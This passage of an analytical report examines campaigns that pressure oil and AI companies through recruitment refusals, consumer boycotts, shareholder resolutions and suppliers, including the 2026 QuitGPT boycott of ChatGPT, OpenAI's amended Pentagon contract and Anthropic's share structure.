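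A ban like Roehampton's can't stop a student from applying to Shell online, so it probably has very little effect on the supply of recruits. Birkbeck, which teaches mainly in the evening, has never been an important source of drilling engineers, and a ban at Imperial College London or Aberdeen would hurt the industry more. The campaign makes more sense as an attempt to stigmatize the industry. A careers service that excludes BP shows students that it disapproves of BP as an employer, much as a college shows disapproval by selling its oil shares.

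### Pledges by law students and advertising workers

Law students in the United States campaigned against Paul, Weiss, a New York law firm that had defended Exxon in climate lawsuits. In January 2020, Harvard students disrupted one of the firm's recruiting receptions. Hundreds of students at leading law schools then pledged not to work for the firm until it dropped Exxon as a client. The organisers later founded Law Students for Climate Accountability, which grades large law firms on their work for and against the fossil fuel industry.

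Paul, Weiss kept Exxon as a client. Firms like it pay new lawyers so well that they have far more applicants than places, and when a student refuses an interview, another applicant takes it. The firm would have had to worry if most of the top students at several schools had signed, or if its partners had started to leave.

The equivalent in advertising is Clean Creatives, a campaign begun in 2020 that asks agencies and individuals to refuse work for fossil fuel companies. More than a thousand agencies have signed. Most are small, and the large groups that handle the oil majors' advertising have stayed out, so agencies that sign are usually giving up business they were unlikely to get.

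After the French group Havas won Shell's media-buying account in 2023, campaigners complained to B Lab, a non-profit that certifies companies as socially responsible. The next year, B Lab withdrew its certification from four Havas agencies over the contract. Havas kept the account, but other agencies that market themselves to clients and recruits as ethical could see that they might lose their certification if they worked for an oil company.

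### Pay in disliked industries

If enough people refuse to work for an industry, it should have to pay the others more. The reasoning is the same as for divestment, except that refusals raise wages instead of the cost of capital. Suppose a hypothetical oil company needs 100 geologists. If 1,000 people could do the job and a tenth of them refuse on principle, 900 are left and the company will barely notice. If only 110 could do it and a fifth refuse, the company can fill just 88 posts and will have to offer more until some of the refusers change their minds.

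People say they want extra money for work they disapprove of. In the 1990s the economist Robert Frank asked Cornell students to choose between pairs of jobs with equal pay. Nearly nine in ten said they would rather write advertisements for the American Cancer Society than for Camel cigarettes, and most of those wanted thousands of dollars a year more to switch. But this was a survey, so the students didn't have to give up any actual pay.

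Data on actual pay are more convincing. Philipp Krueger, Daniel Metzger and Jiaxin Wu used Swedish records that match workers to employers and found that people earn roughly a tenth less in more environmentally sustainable sectors. The gap was wider for highly skilled workers, who can be choosier about where they work. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski found that chief executives of tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earn more than their counterparts elsewhere. Neither result proves that stigma is the cause, because dirty industries also tend to offer less secure jobs and less pleasant workplaces, and researchers can't adjust for all of these differences.

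Even so, a gap of that size would cost a company far more than divestment. Exxon has about 60,000 employees. If each costs it $200,000 a year (a guess), paying them a tenth more would cost $1.2 billion a year. The increase in the cost of capital that Berk and van Binsbergen estimate would cost a company worth $500 billion about $20 million a year. The comparison overstates the effect of the recruitment campaigns, since people avoided jobs in polluting industries long before anyone asked them to sign a pledge. Exxon could also still afford the higher pay, since $1.2 billion is little more than 2 percent of the cash its operations brought in last year.

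### Why petroleum engineering lost its students

Campaigners often cite falling enrolment in American petroleum engineering courses as proof that young people are turning away from oil. Undergraduate enrolment peaked at more than 11,000 in the mid-2010s and had fallen by about three-quarters by 2023, according to figures that Lloyd Heinze of Texas Tech University collects.

The oil price explains most of the fall in enrolment. It dropped from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016, and companies laid off huge numbers of engineers. Enrolment had reached a similar peak in the early 1980s, then fell by more than 80 percent after the oil price crashed in 1986, when hardly any students had heard of global warming. In 2021 the University of Calgary stopped admitting students to its oil and gas engineering degree, though it is in the middle of Canada's oil country, where few people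 think of oil as a shameful career.

Stigma may have slowed the recovery in enrolment. When oil rose back above $100 in 2022, students did not return in large numbers as they had in the boom before 2014. But students who expect governments to phase out oil have a good practical reason to study something else, whatever they think of oil companies, and enrolment figures don't distinguish career worries from disapproval.

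The industry can also manage with fewer petroleum engineers by retraining chemical and mechanical engineers and using software to do some of the work. The tools that Microsoft's staff objected to are partly for this purpose. Barclays analysts estimated in 2020 that digital services could save oil and gas producers $150 billion a year.

### Amazon's employees try again

Tech workers were in such demand in 2019, as GeekWire noted, that they had a lot of leverage over their employers. An engineer who quit Amazon could easily find another job, and Amazon would have struggled to replace her. Engineers now have a harder time finding work, and Amazon can replace them more easily.

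In late November 2025, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published a second open letter, this time to Bezos's successor, Andy Jassy. The signatories accused the company of "casting aside its climate goals to build AI". They demanded that it run every data centre on new, local renewable power around the clock, stop building custom AI for oil drilling, and publish a detailed plan for meeting its climate commitments. They also wanted Amazon to give non-managers a say in how it uses AI and whether it lays people off because of AI, and to end work that supports surveillance and mass deportation.

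The letter has 1,235 signatures from staff ranging from principal engineers to warehouse packers, identified only by job title. Amazon had about 1.53 million employees at the time, according to Fortune (2025), so about one in 1,200 signed. In 2019 the share was around one in 80. Amazon has hired mostly warehouse workers since then, which exaggerates the drop, but the number of signatures has also fallen. People who signed their names in 2019 and 2020 now prefer not to.

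They have reason to be careful. Amazon laid off 30,000 office workers in the eight months to June 2026, and Jassy has said he expects AI to let the company employ fewer people. The signatories wrote that Amazon was investing in a future "where it's easier to discard us". If they are right, a threat to quit will be less effective each year, except from the few specialists who build the AI.

Amazon set a new climate goal in November 2026. By 2030 it aims to cut the carbon emitted per unit of electricity it uses by 65 percent from the 2019 level, as its sustainability chief explained in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030* (Hurst, 2026). The letter asked for something like this interim target, though nothing shows that it prompted the goal. The goal also doesn't limit total emissions. If Amazon's electricity use grows to more than 2.9 times its 2019 level, its emissions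 from electricity will rise even if it meets the goal, and Google's use has already grown by more than that. Newsday's *Amazon's standard-bearer act on climate is wearing thin* (2026), a Bloomberg opinion column, appeared three days later.

Some of the group's members have also begun to press governments. In June 2026, three Amazon employees spoke for stricter data centre rules at a Seattle city hearing, according to Rogelberg's *'Big Tech is desperate'* (2026). The council voted to halt new data centres for one year after a public outcry over plans for five large complexes. Amazon said it had no plans to build any in the city.

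## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

Customers who object to a tech company's conduct can leave without risking their jobs. In early 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT asked people to stop using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to protest the company's ties to the Trump administration. It became the largest consumer boycott of an AI product so far. OpenAI tightened a contract with the Pentagon at the height of the boycott, but ChatGPT ended the year with far more users and subscribers than it had in February.

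QuitGPT began in January, when it became public that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections) that supports Donald Trump. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* describes a second grievance, that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with a tool that ran on an OpenAI model.

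In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers told Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech whistleblowers, that they wanted OpenAI's executives to stop giving money to Trump and to the tech industry's super PACs. They also wanted the company to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not oppose AI itself.

### Why the organisers chose ChatGPT

QuitGPT argued on its website that ChatGPT's lead was fragile. It said that OpenAI was losing a lot of money and that ChatGPT's users were mostly young and progressive. Many of them, it said, had never heard of alternatives such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. The campaign argued that if enough of them left, the chief executives of other companies would hesitate to help Trump.

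The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman made a similar case in the Irish Examiner article *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. He compared OpenAI to the bus company that civil rights campaigners boycotted in the segregated South, and wrote that investors were watching its subscriber numbers so closely that "every cancellation registers". He thought earlier campaigns against Facebook and Amazon had failed because they asked too much of people. Leaving Facebook meant losing family photos and community groups, but ChatGPT users could switch to another chatbot.

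ChatGPT's market share was already falling before the boycott. It fell from 69 percent of the US market for chatbot apps in January 2025 to 45 percent a year later, according to the technology writer Alberto in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* Gemini and Grok picked up almost all of the lost share. Grok gained more than Gemini, although its owner, Elon Musk, was himself a major Trump donor. Most of the users who switched were probably looking for a better or cheaper product.

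OpenAI could have met some of QuitGPT's demands at little expense. Brockman could stop donating without any loss of revenue, though the company might lose some goodwill in Washington, and that goodwill turned out to be more valuable than it had seemed in January.

### The Pentagon deal

Anthropic is an AI lab (a company that develops the most capable general AI models) founded by former OpenAI employees. In February it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military's use of Claude, because it did not believe the contracts on offer would prevent mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On Friday 27 February the Trump administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of government work. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon a few hours later, as City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash* recounts.

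The next day OpenAI published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The military could use OpenAI's models on classified work for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic and better ways to enforce them. The models would run only on cloud servers, behind OpenAI's own safety filters, and its engineers would work alongside the military's staff. The company also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms, and that it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

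Many users saw a simpler story, in which Anthropic had been punished for standing by its principles and OpenAI had taken the business. This was a much better cause for a boycott than a résumé-screening tool, and Anthropic's chatbot was an obvious alternative to ChatGPT.

### What the numbers count

QuitGPT claimed 700,000 supporters in February, Futurism reported. It claimed 1.5 million by 2 March, according to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026), 2.5 million later that week, and four million by June.

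These totals come from the campaign itself and include anyone who shared the boycott on social media, even people who kept using ChatGPT. According to TechRadar, about 17,000 people had signed the pledge on the website at one point in February, about 2 percent of the 700,000. Even if all 2.5 million had quit, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3 percent of its 900 million weekly users.

The organisers estimate that they directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations of paid subscriptions. Psst.org did not verify this. If the estimate is right, and each of those people paid the standard $20 a month, OpenAI lost about $48 million a year, or 0.16% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

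Better evidence comes from the market research firm Sensor Tower, although its figures are estimates too. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reports that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. Over the first four days, uninstalls ran at three times their average for the previous month. QuitGPT's organisers say "almost 600%", without giving a source. Lee doesn't say how many people uninstalled the app, so the number could still be small, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

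The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell 13 percent that Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. Part of the drop was probably the usual weekend dip, because use was only 2 percent below the previous week's. Shell lost a far larger share of its German sales during the Brent Spar boycott.

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on the Saturday, and on the Monday it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. The App Store ranking reflects new downloads, so an app can top it while most people still use another. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. Claude had already been rising before the deal, from 124th place in late January to roughly the top 20 or 30 by 22 February.

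The boycott mattered far more to Anthropic than to OpenAI because Claude had a much smaller mobile audience than ChatGPT. If one percent of ChatGPT's mobile users had switched to Claude, the loss would have barely affected OpenAI, but Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60 percent.

### ChatGPT kept growing

| | Late February 2026 | July 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | Over 900 million | About 1 billion | 1.2 billion |
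| Paying subscribers | About 59 million | No figure | Over 100 million |
| Revenue at a yearly rate | $23 billion | $40 billion | $50 billion |

The February subscriber figure is the sum of the 50 million consumers and 9 million business users that Search Engine Land reported. Faisal (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the December total covers both groups, so subscriptions grew by roughly 70 percent. The February revenue figure is four times the first quarter's revenue, which was $5.7 billion according to Sacra's *OpenAI*.

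The user numbers overstate how many people use ChatGPT. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) explains that OpenAI's researchers have counted accounts and browser cookies, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, can be counted twice. This double counting can't easily explain the growth in users, unless OpenAI changed its method in the meantime.

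ChatGPT's user counts show no sign that a large group left in March. It went from 800 million to 900 million weekly users between October and February, and took about as long to add the next 100 million. It might still have grown faster without the boycott. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and got there seven months late, but it had already missed that deadline before QuitGPT existed.

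OpenAI missed several monthly sales targets in early 2026 and had trouble keeping subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Some of the subscribers who left may have been boycotting the company. But the report attributed the missed sales targets to Anthropic's gains among programmers and businesses, who were mostly choosing a product for work.

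Investors were less nervous than Bregman expected. OpenAI had announced a $110 billion funding round just before the boycott surged, and the round had grown to $122 billion when it closed on 31 March. Revenue did stall at a yearly rate of $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that insiders blamed the disappointing launch of a new model, GPT-6.2.

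### The amended contract

The boycott may have affected OpenAI's Pentagon contract more than its revenue. The original terms barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which seemed to permit monitoring within limits. They also relied on existing law, which lets American agencies buy a great deal of personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers. An AI model could search that data for one person's movements far faster than human analysts. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the first version "left legitimate questions unanswered" about new forms of legal surveillance, TechRadar reported.

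On Monday 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced new terms. They made three changes:

- The Pentagon may not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals.
- That ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with personal data that the government has bought.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies can't use the system without a new agreement.

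Altman admitted that the original announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Pentagon had agreed to the changes but nobody had formally signed them by 3 March, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The second change was an improvement because it dealt with surveillance that the law allows. But a ban on "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance may not protect Americans whose messages the military picks up while watching foreigners, and it doesn't protect foreigners at all. The clauses that OpenAI published also don't mention the NSA, and OpenAI says only that the Pentagon "affirmed" that part. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's "muddled messaging" that week had raised more doubts about how far it would go for the government.

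The clause on weapons did not change. It forbids OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so it adds little elsewhere. OpenAI replies that such a weapon would need a model running on board, while the contract allows models to run only on cloud servers. It also says the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the terms by rewriting its policy.

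QuitGPT therefore got much of what it wanted on surveillance and nothing new on weapons. In the Psst.org interview, held after the amendment, the organisers still demanded that the executives stop making political donations.

### How much the boycott caused

Like OpenAI's users, journalists and lawyers were criticizing the contract that weekend. Almost 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had signed a letter backing Anthropic, according to Townhall. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that Altman sent the new terms to his staff before he posted them publicly. That suggests he was at least as worried about employees as about customers.

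The amendment's contents also suggest that the experts influenced it. Few people delete an app because of a loophole for commercially bought data, but a surveillance lawyer or an OpenAI researcher would raise that issue. The boycott more likely affected how quickly OpenAI acted. The company could see the uninstalls and one-star reviews within hours, and it renegotiated a military contract over a weekend.

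OpenAI had little to lose by conceding, so *C* in Johnston's rule was close to zero. According to OpenAI, the Pentagon already considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, so neither side gave up much by putting a ban in writing. A few more weeks of bad headlines would therefore have been enough to make OpenAI concede, even without the threat of losing many customers. This fits King's finding that boycotts win concessions mainly when the press covers them. Because OpenAI gave up so little, the amendment is weak evidence that a boycott could win a larger concession, such as the cancellation of the whole contract.

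### Moving to another lab

Switching chatbots takes a few minutes and costs nothing. By early 2026 one in five people who used chatbot apps had more than one installed, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023, according to Alberto. Anthropic had also just removed one of the few reasons to stay with ChatGPT by releasing a feature that imports a user's "memory", the personal details a chatbot has stored from earlier conversations.

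Because switching chatbots is easy, people can abandon a boycott as easily as they join it. Someone who left ChatGPT in March could return in June, when OpenAI released a better model, without telling anybody. Businesses find it harder to leave because they have contracts and software built around a particular model. They also provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and QuitGPT has tried to reach some of these larger customers. The organisers say 500 people at the University of Edinburgh signed a call to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year.

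QuitGPT did not mind people moving to a competitor, because it wanted to show AI companies that customers would punish one kind of conduct and reward another. Claude's new users partly made up for the government business Anthropic lost. Other labs may remember that, but they may also remember that ChatGPT added 300 million weekly users in the following nine months.

This kind of boycott doesn't slow AI development. People who left ChatGPT for Claude still paid for AI, much as German drivers who avoided Shell in 1995 still bought petrol. Anthropic can spend their subscriptions on training its next model, just as OpenAI would have. If stronger competition makes both labs hurry, the boycott could even speed up development slightly.

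People who think the technology itself is too dangerous would need to ask for something else. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a boycott of all generative AI (*The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, 2026), arguing that the labs have no serious plan for managing its risks. Much of his evidence came from Anthropic, the company QuitGPT's supporters had been switching to. He quoted Evan Hubinger, an employee there, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to make superintelligent AI safe.

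Unlike QuitGPT, Marcus's boycott would reduce the money going into AI if enough people joined. But it fails Bregman's test because it asks people to give up chatbots altogether. Someone who uses one every day at work would find that much harder than switching apps, and their employer may not allow it.

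## Shareholders, lenders and cloud partners of AI companies

A ChatGPT user who joins a boycott usually withholds $20 a month, while investors, lenders and cloud companies supply AI labs with money and computing power worth billions. Campaigners might therefore hope to influence the labs through them, as they influenced coal mines through banks and insurers. Most of the financial tactics used against oil companies work less well against AI labs, because founders or a nonprofit control most of the labs and investors have been eager to fund them. Cloud providers look like more promising targets, since Microsoft has already cut off a customer under pressure, but the biggest providers own part of the labs they supply.

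### What AI resolutions ask for

Most shareholder resolutions about AI go to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta. Average support for them at those three companies fell from 21.4 percent of the vote in 2024 to 9.8 percent in 2025 and 7.6 percent in 2026, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). The number of resolutions reached double figures for the first time in 2026.

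| Request in 2026 | Company | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Report on meeting climate promises despite AI's energy use | Amazon | 18.4% |
| | Alphabet | 7.4% |
| | Meta | 6.9% |
| Report on the risks of misusing outside data to train AI | Alphabet | 12.3% |
| | Meta | 10.2% |
| Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet | 3.7% |
| Set up an AI advisory council focused on workers | Amazon | 0.001% |

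None of the requests in the table would have slowed AI development, and most were only for a report. The falling average partly reflects a general loss of interest in such resolutions. Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, reports that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have pulled back from them. The average also depends on which resolutions shareholders file each year. Support for the climate request at Amazon fell much less, from 20.1 percent in 2025.

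Kelly Poole of As You Sow, one of the groups behind the climate requests, told Raimonde that the percentage mattered less than the chance to warn other investors. A resolution can also have an effect before the vote. In October 2025 Alphabet created a board committee on risk and compliance, though nobody has shown that shareholders prompted the change. Alphabet then cited the new committee as a reason to reject the request about its audit committee.

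Amazon succeeded in a larger share of its attempts to keep shareholder resolutions off its ballot in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025, it tried to exclude twelve resolutions across all subjects. The SEC's staff agreed with it on five, shareholders withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026, after the staff had stopped reviewing most such requests, Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote.

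### The vote on Alphabet's data

The request about training data came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, and was the most popular AI resolution at Alphabet. Measuring ordinary shareholders' support for it requires excluding the founders' votes.

Alphabet has dual-class shares, meaning that some shares, usually the founders', carry more votes than others. Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B shares carry ten, and Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the Class B shares, so they control 52.9 percent of the votes although they own less than a fifth of the company.

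Alphabet's *2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026) gives the result, here in millions of votes. There were 1,510.6 for the resolution, 10,806.8 against and 53.0 abstentions, which Alphabet treats as votes against. Support was therefore

1,510.6 / (1,510.6 + 10,806.8 + 53.0) = 1,510.6 / 12,370.4 = 12.2%.

Glass Lewis gets 12.3 percent because it leaves out the abstentions. In its proxy statement, Alphabet (2026) reported 835.78 million Class B shares, which carry 8,357.8 million votes. If every one of those shares voted with the board, against the resolution, removing them leaves

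1,510.6 / (12,370.4 − 8,357.8) = 1,510.6 / 4,012.6 = 37.6%.

Alphabet doesn't publish results by class, so nobody outside the company can check the assumption that all Class B holders voted against the resolution. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data vendor, makes the same calculation and calls the method conservative. But the method gives the highest possible figure for Class A support, which was lower than 37.6 percent if any Class B holders supported the resolution or didn't vote. For example, if the directors and executives, who hold 92 percent of Class B, all voted against it and the other Class B holders didn't vote, Class A support was 32 percent.

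Either way, about a third of the ordinary vote went against the board, which is a much stronger protest than 12 percent. The resolution would still have failed without the founders' votes. By the same method, though, 96 percent of the ordinary vote supported a resolution to give every share one vote, which officially received 31 percent. Class A shares carry only 41 percent of all votes, so their holders could not pass a resolution alone even if they all agreed.

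Alphabet can also raise money without weakening the founders' control. In the prospectus for a 2026 share sale, Alphabet calculated that Class B shares would still carry 58.8 percent of the votes afterwards.

### Who controls the labs

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 with an even more unusual voting structure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The public bought Class A shares, which together carry the other 49.9 percent.

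That general vote elects only three of the seven directors. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Anthropic set up the trust to balance profit against its stated mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. They have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

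If a fund like Engine No. 1 nominated three candidates for Anthropic's board, the founders could use the Class F share to defeat all three, even if every Class A holder supported them. The trust's four directors would not be up for election. The fund couldn't get even the full 49.9 percent of the vote, because the founders also own Class A shares. Each founder has about 240 million, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they own almost 1.7 billion, more than the 1.1 billion sold in the listing. Anthropic warned investors that Class A shareholders will usually have no influence on the result of a vote.

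There are two exceptions. If the founders can't reach a majority, the company that holds the Class F share must split that share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders could decide. The share disappears if the number of founders in that company stays below three for 90 days.

Campaigners would therefore do better to approach the founders, the trustees or the staff. The trustees may be the easiest to persuade that safety is worth a lower profit, since they lose nothing if the share price falls. But the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, with little expertise in AI safety.

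The other large AI companies vary, but shareholders could replace a hostile board at only two of those below.

| Company | Who controls the board | Position of other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with 53% of votes | Can file resolutions but not win them |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with 61% of votes | Can file resolutions but not win them |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four directors; the founders can decide the other three | Can decide a vote only if the founders disagree |
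| OpenAI | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation | The public can't yet buy shares on an exchange |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Can buy shares only in SpaceX as a whole |
| Amazon and Microsoft | All shareholders, with one vote a share | Could replace the board, as at Exxon |

OpenAI turned its business into a more conventional company in October 2025. Bret Taylor, its board chair, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" (Taylor, 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received a 27 percent stake and access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but not control. In June 2026 OpenAI said that it had confidentially filed for a listing and that "it may be a while".

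xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, belongs to Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceX listed in June and raised at least $75 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An investor who objects to Grok has to sell a rocket and satellite business too.

Activist shareholders could in theory gather enough votes to win a proxy fight at Amazon or Microsoft, both important partners of AI labs. But Engine No. 1 won at Exxon because the company had performed badly for years. A fund that wanted Microsoft to be more careful about AI would have to convince index fund managers that caution would make them money.

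### Refusing to buy new shares

Unlike Exxon, AI labs raise huge sums by selling new shares, so investors who refuse to buy could in principle hurt them immediately. Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May 2026. It then received about $91.6 billion from its listing in November and $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). The three sales brought in more than $182 billion in total. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a round that closed in March.

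A boycott of the new shares would have harmed Anthropic by lowering their price. The company sold about 1.42 billion new shares in November at $83 each, including the private sale. If a boycott by ethical investors had lowered the price by 5 percent, Anthropic would have received $5.9 billion less. It could have made up the difference by selling another 75 million shares, less than half a percent of the company, and the founders would have kept 50.1 percent of the votes.

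Even a 5 percent discount is probably far more than a campaign could achieve. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that ethical investing changes the cost of capital by about half a basis point. Suppose investors want a 10 percent return from a company whose profits they expect to grow 7 percent a year forever (a simplification). The company is then worth a year's payout divided by 3 percent, and raising the required return by half a basis point lowers that value by less than 0.2 percent. For Anthropic's November sales, that comes to about $200 million.

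Chip makers' shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported, and investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI would pay off. Anthropic's listing valued it at about $1.5 trillion, down from an expected $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At the higher valuation, the same shares would have raised roughly $39 billion more. Anthropic went ahead anyway, and after its first week it was worth $1.6 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). A divestment campaign would hardly have stopped a sale that Anthropic completed despite losing a quarter of its expected value.

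The timing is also bad for campaigners. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, by Mowshowitz's count, and expected to keep about $117 billion from the November sales after fees. About $71 billion of its commitments falls due in the year after September 2026. At that rate, it could pay its suppliers for more than three years without earning or raising more money. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, so it may eventually have to return to investors.

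OpenAI is more exposed because it hasn't yet raised money on the stock market and has had to lower its target valuation to $1.25 trillion. But it doesn't depend on universities and churches for funding. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank promised the first $110 billion of its last round, and all three had business reasons to invest. Campaigners would have had to persuade these partners to withhold that money.

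### Suppliers that own part of their rivals

An AI lab rents most of its computing power, and few companies can supply enough of it. This resembles the soy trade, where campaigners reached thousands of farmers through a handful of buyers. In AI, however, the suppliers have much more to lose by refusing to serve a lab.

Google rents chips and data-centre capacity to Anthropic, owns about 13 percent of the company, and competes with it through Gemini. At Anthropic's November valuation, Google's stake was worth around $200 billion. Google paid $10 billion for new shares that month and has agreed to provide up to $10 billion more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. If Google stopped supplying Anthropic, Gemini would gain customers, but Google would lose a large cloud customer and reduce the value of its stake.

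Amazon owns about 15 percent of Anthropic and sells it cloud services. It has also invested in OpenAI and develops its own AI models. Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI and bought shares in Anthropic in November. It also sells cloud services to both labs and offers its own AI products. If campaigners drove one lab out of business, each of these companies could still profit from another.

The chip designer Broadcom supplies equipment to Anthropic, has offered to lend it money for the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares in November. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that company's roughly $35 billion of debt. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom could lose money as a supplier, a guarantor and a shareholder at once.

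Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, all suppliers to Anthropic, have no say in its elections because they hold Class N shares, which generally carry no vote. Their influence comes from contracts, which set the conditions for financing and what happens if Anthropic misses a payment. Zinner cautions that there is no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, another rival because it owns xAI, looks the easiest to end, since either side can cancel with ninety days' notice. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029. That is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 22 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If SpaceX cancelled, Anthropic would have three months to replace the capacity. SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in payments, though it could use the chips to train Grok.

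Campaigners who object only to Anthropic's conduct might accept that result. Those who want to slow AI down would gain little, because the computing power would move to another lab. They would need several suppliers to refuse together, and a joint refusal by companies that compete with the lab would be an obvious target for antitrust regulators.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Campaigners have got a cloud provider to change its conduct at least once. In August 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinian civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

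Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Later that month protesters from No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees that takes its name from Microsoft's cloud service, set up a camp at the company's headquarters. Some then occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, and Microsoft fired several employees over the protests. On 25 September Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said Microsoft does not allow its technology to be used for mass surveillance of civilians, and he thanked the Guardian for its reporting.

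The press reports were probably the decisive cause. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, and in May Microsoft had said that a review found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza. The reports gave Microsoft specific claims to check, and it found evidence supporting some of them. The protests made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the story, but their separate effect is impossible to measure.

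Microsoft's concession was real but narrow. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and gave up little by enforcing an existing rule. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If it did, the surveillance continued with another supplier, just as some coal companies found other banks.

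The same approach could work against a small AI lab or a lab's customer that was clearly breaking a cloud provider's rules. It would be much harder to use against OpenAI or Anthropic, because each is worth far more to its cloud providers than one military unit was to Microsoft, and developing a dangerous model doesn't necessarily break any rule in a cloud contract. Campaigners could start by asking providers to add a rule, such as requiring labs to let outside experts test their most capable models. A provider would give up much less by agreeing to that than by refusing to serve a lab.

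### Data-centre lenders

Developers usually borrow to build a data centre and repay the loan from the rent. The lender therefore cares whether the building will be ready on time and whether the tenant will keep paying until the loan is repaid. Some leases are very long, such as the developer TeraWulf's twenty-year lease of a Kentucky campus to Anthropic.

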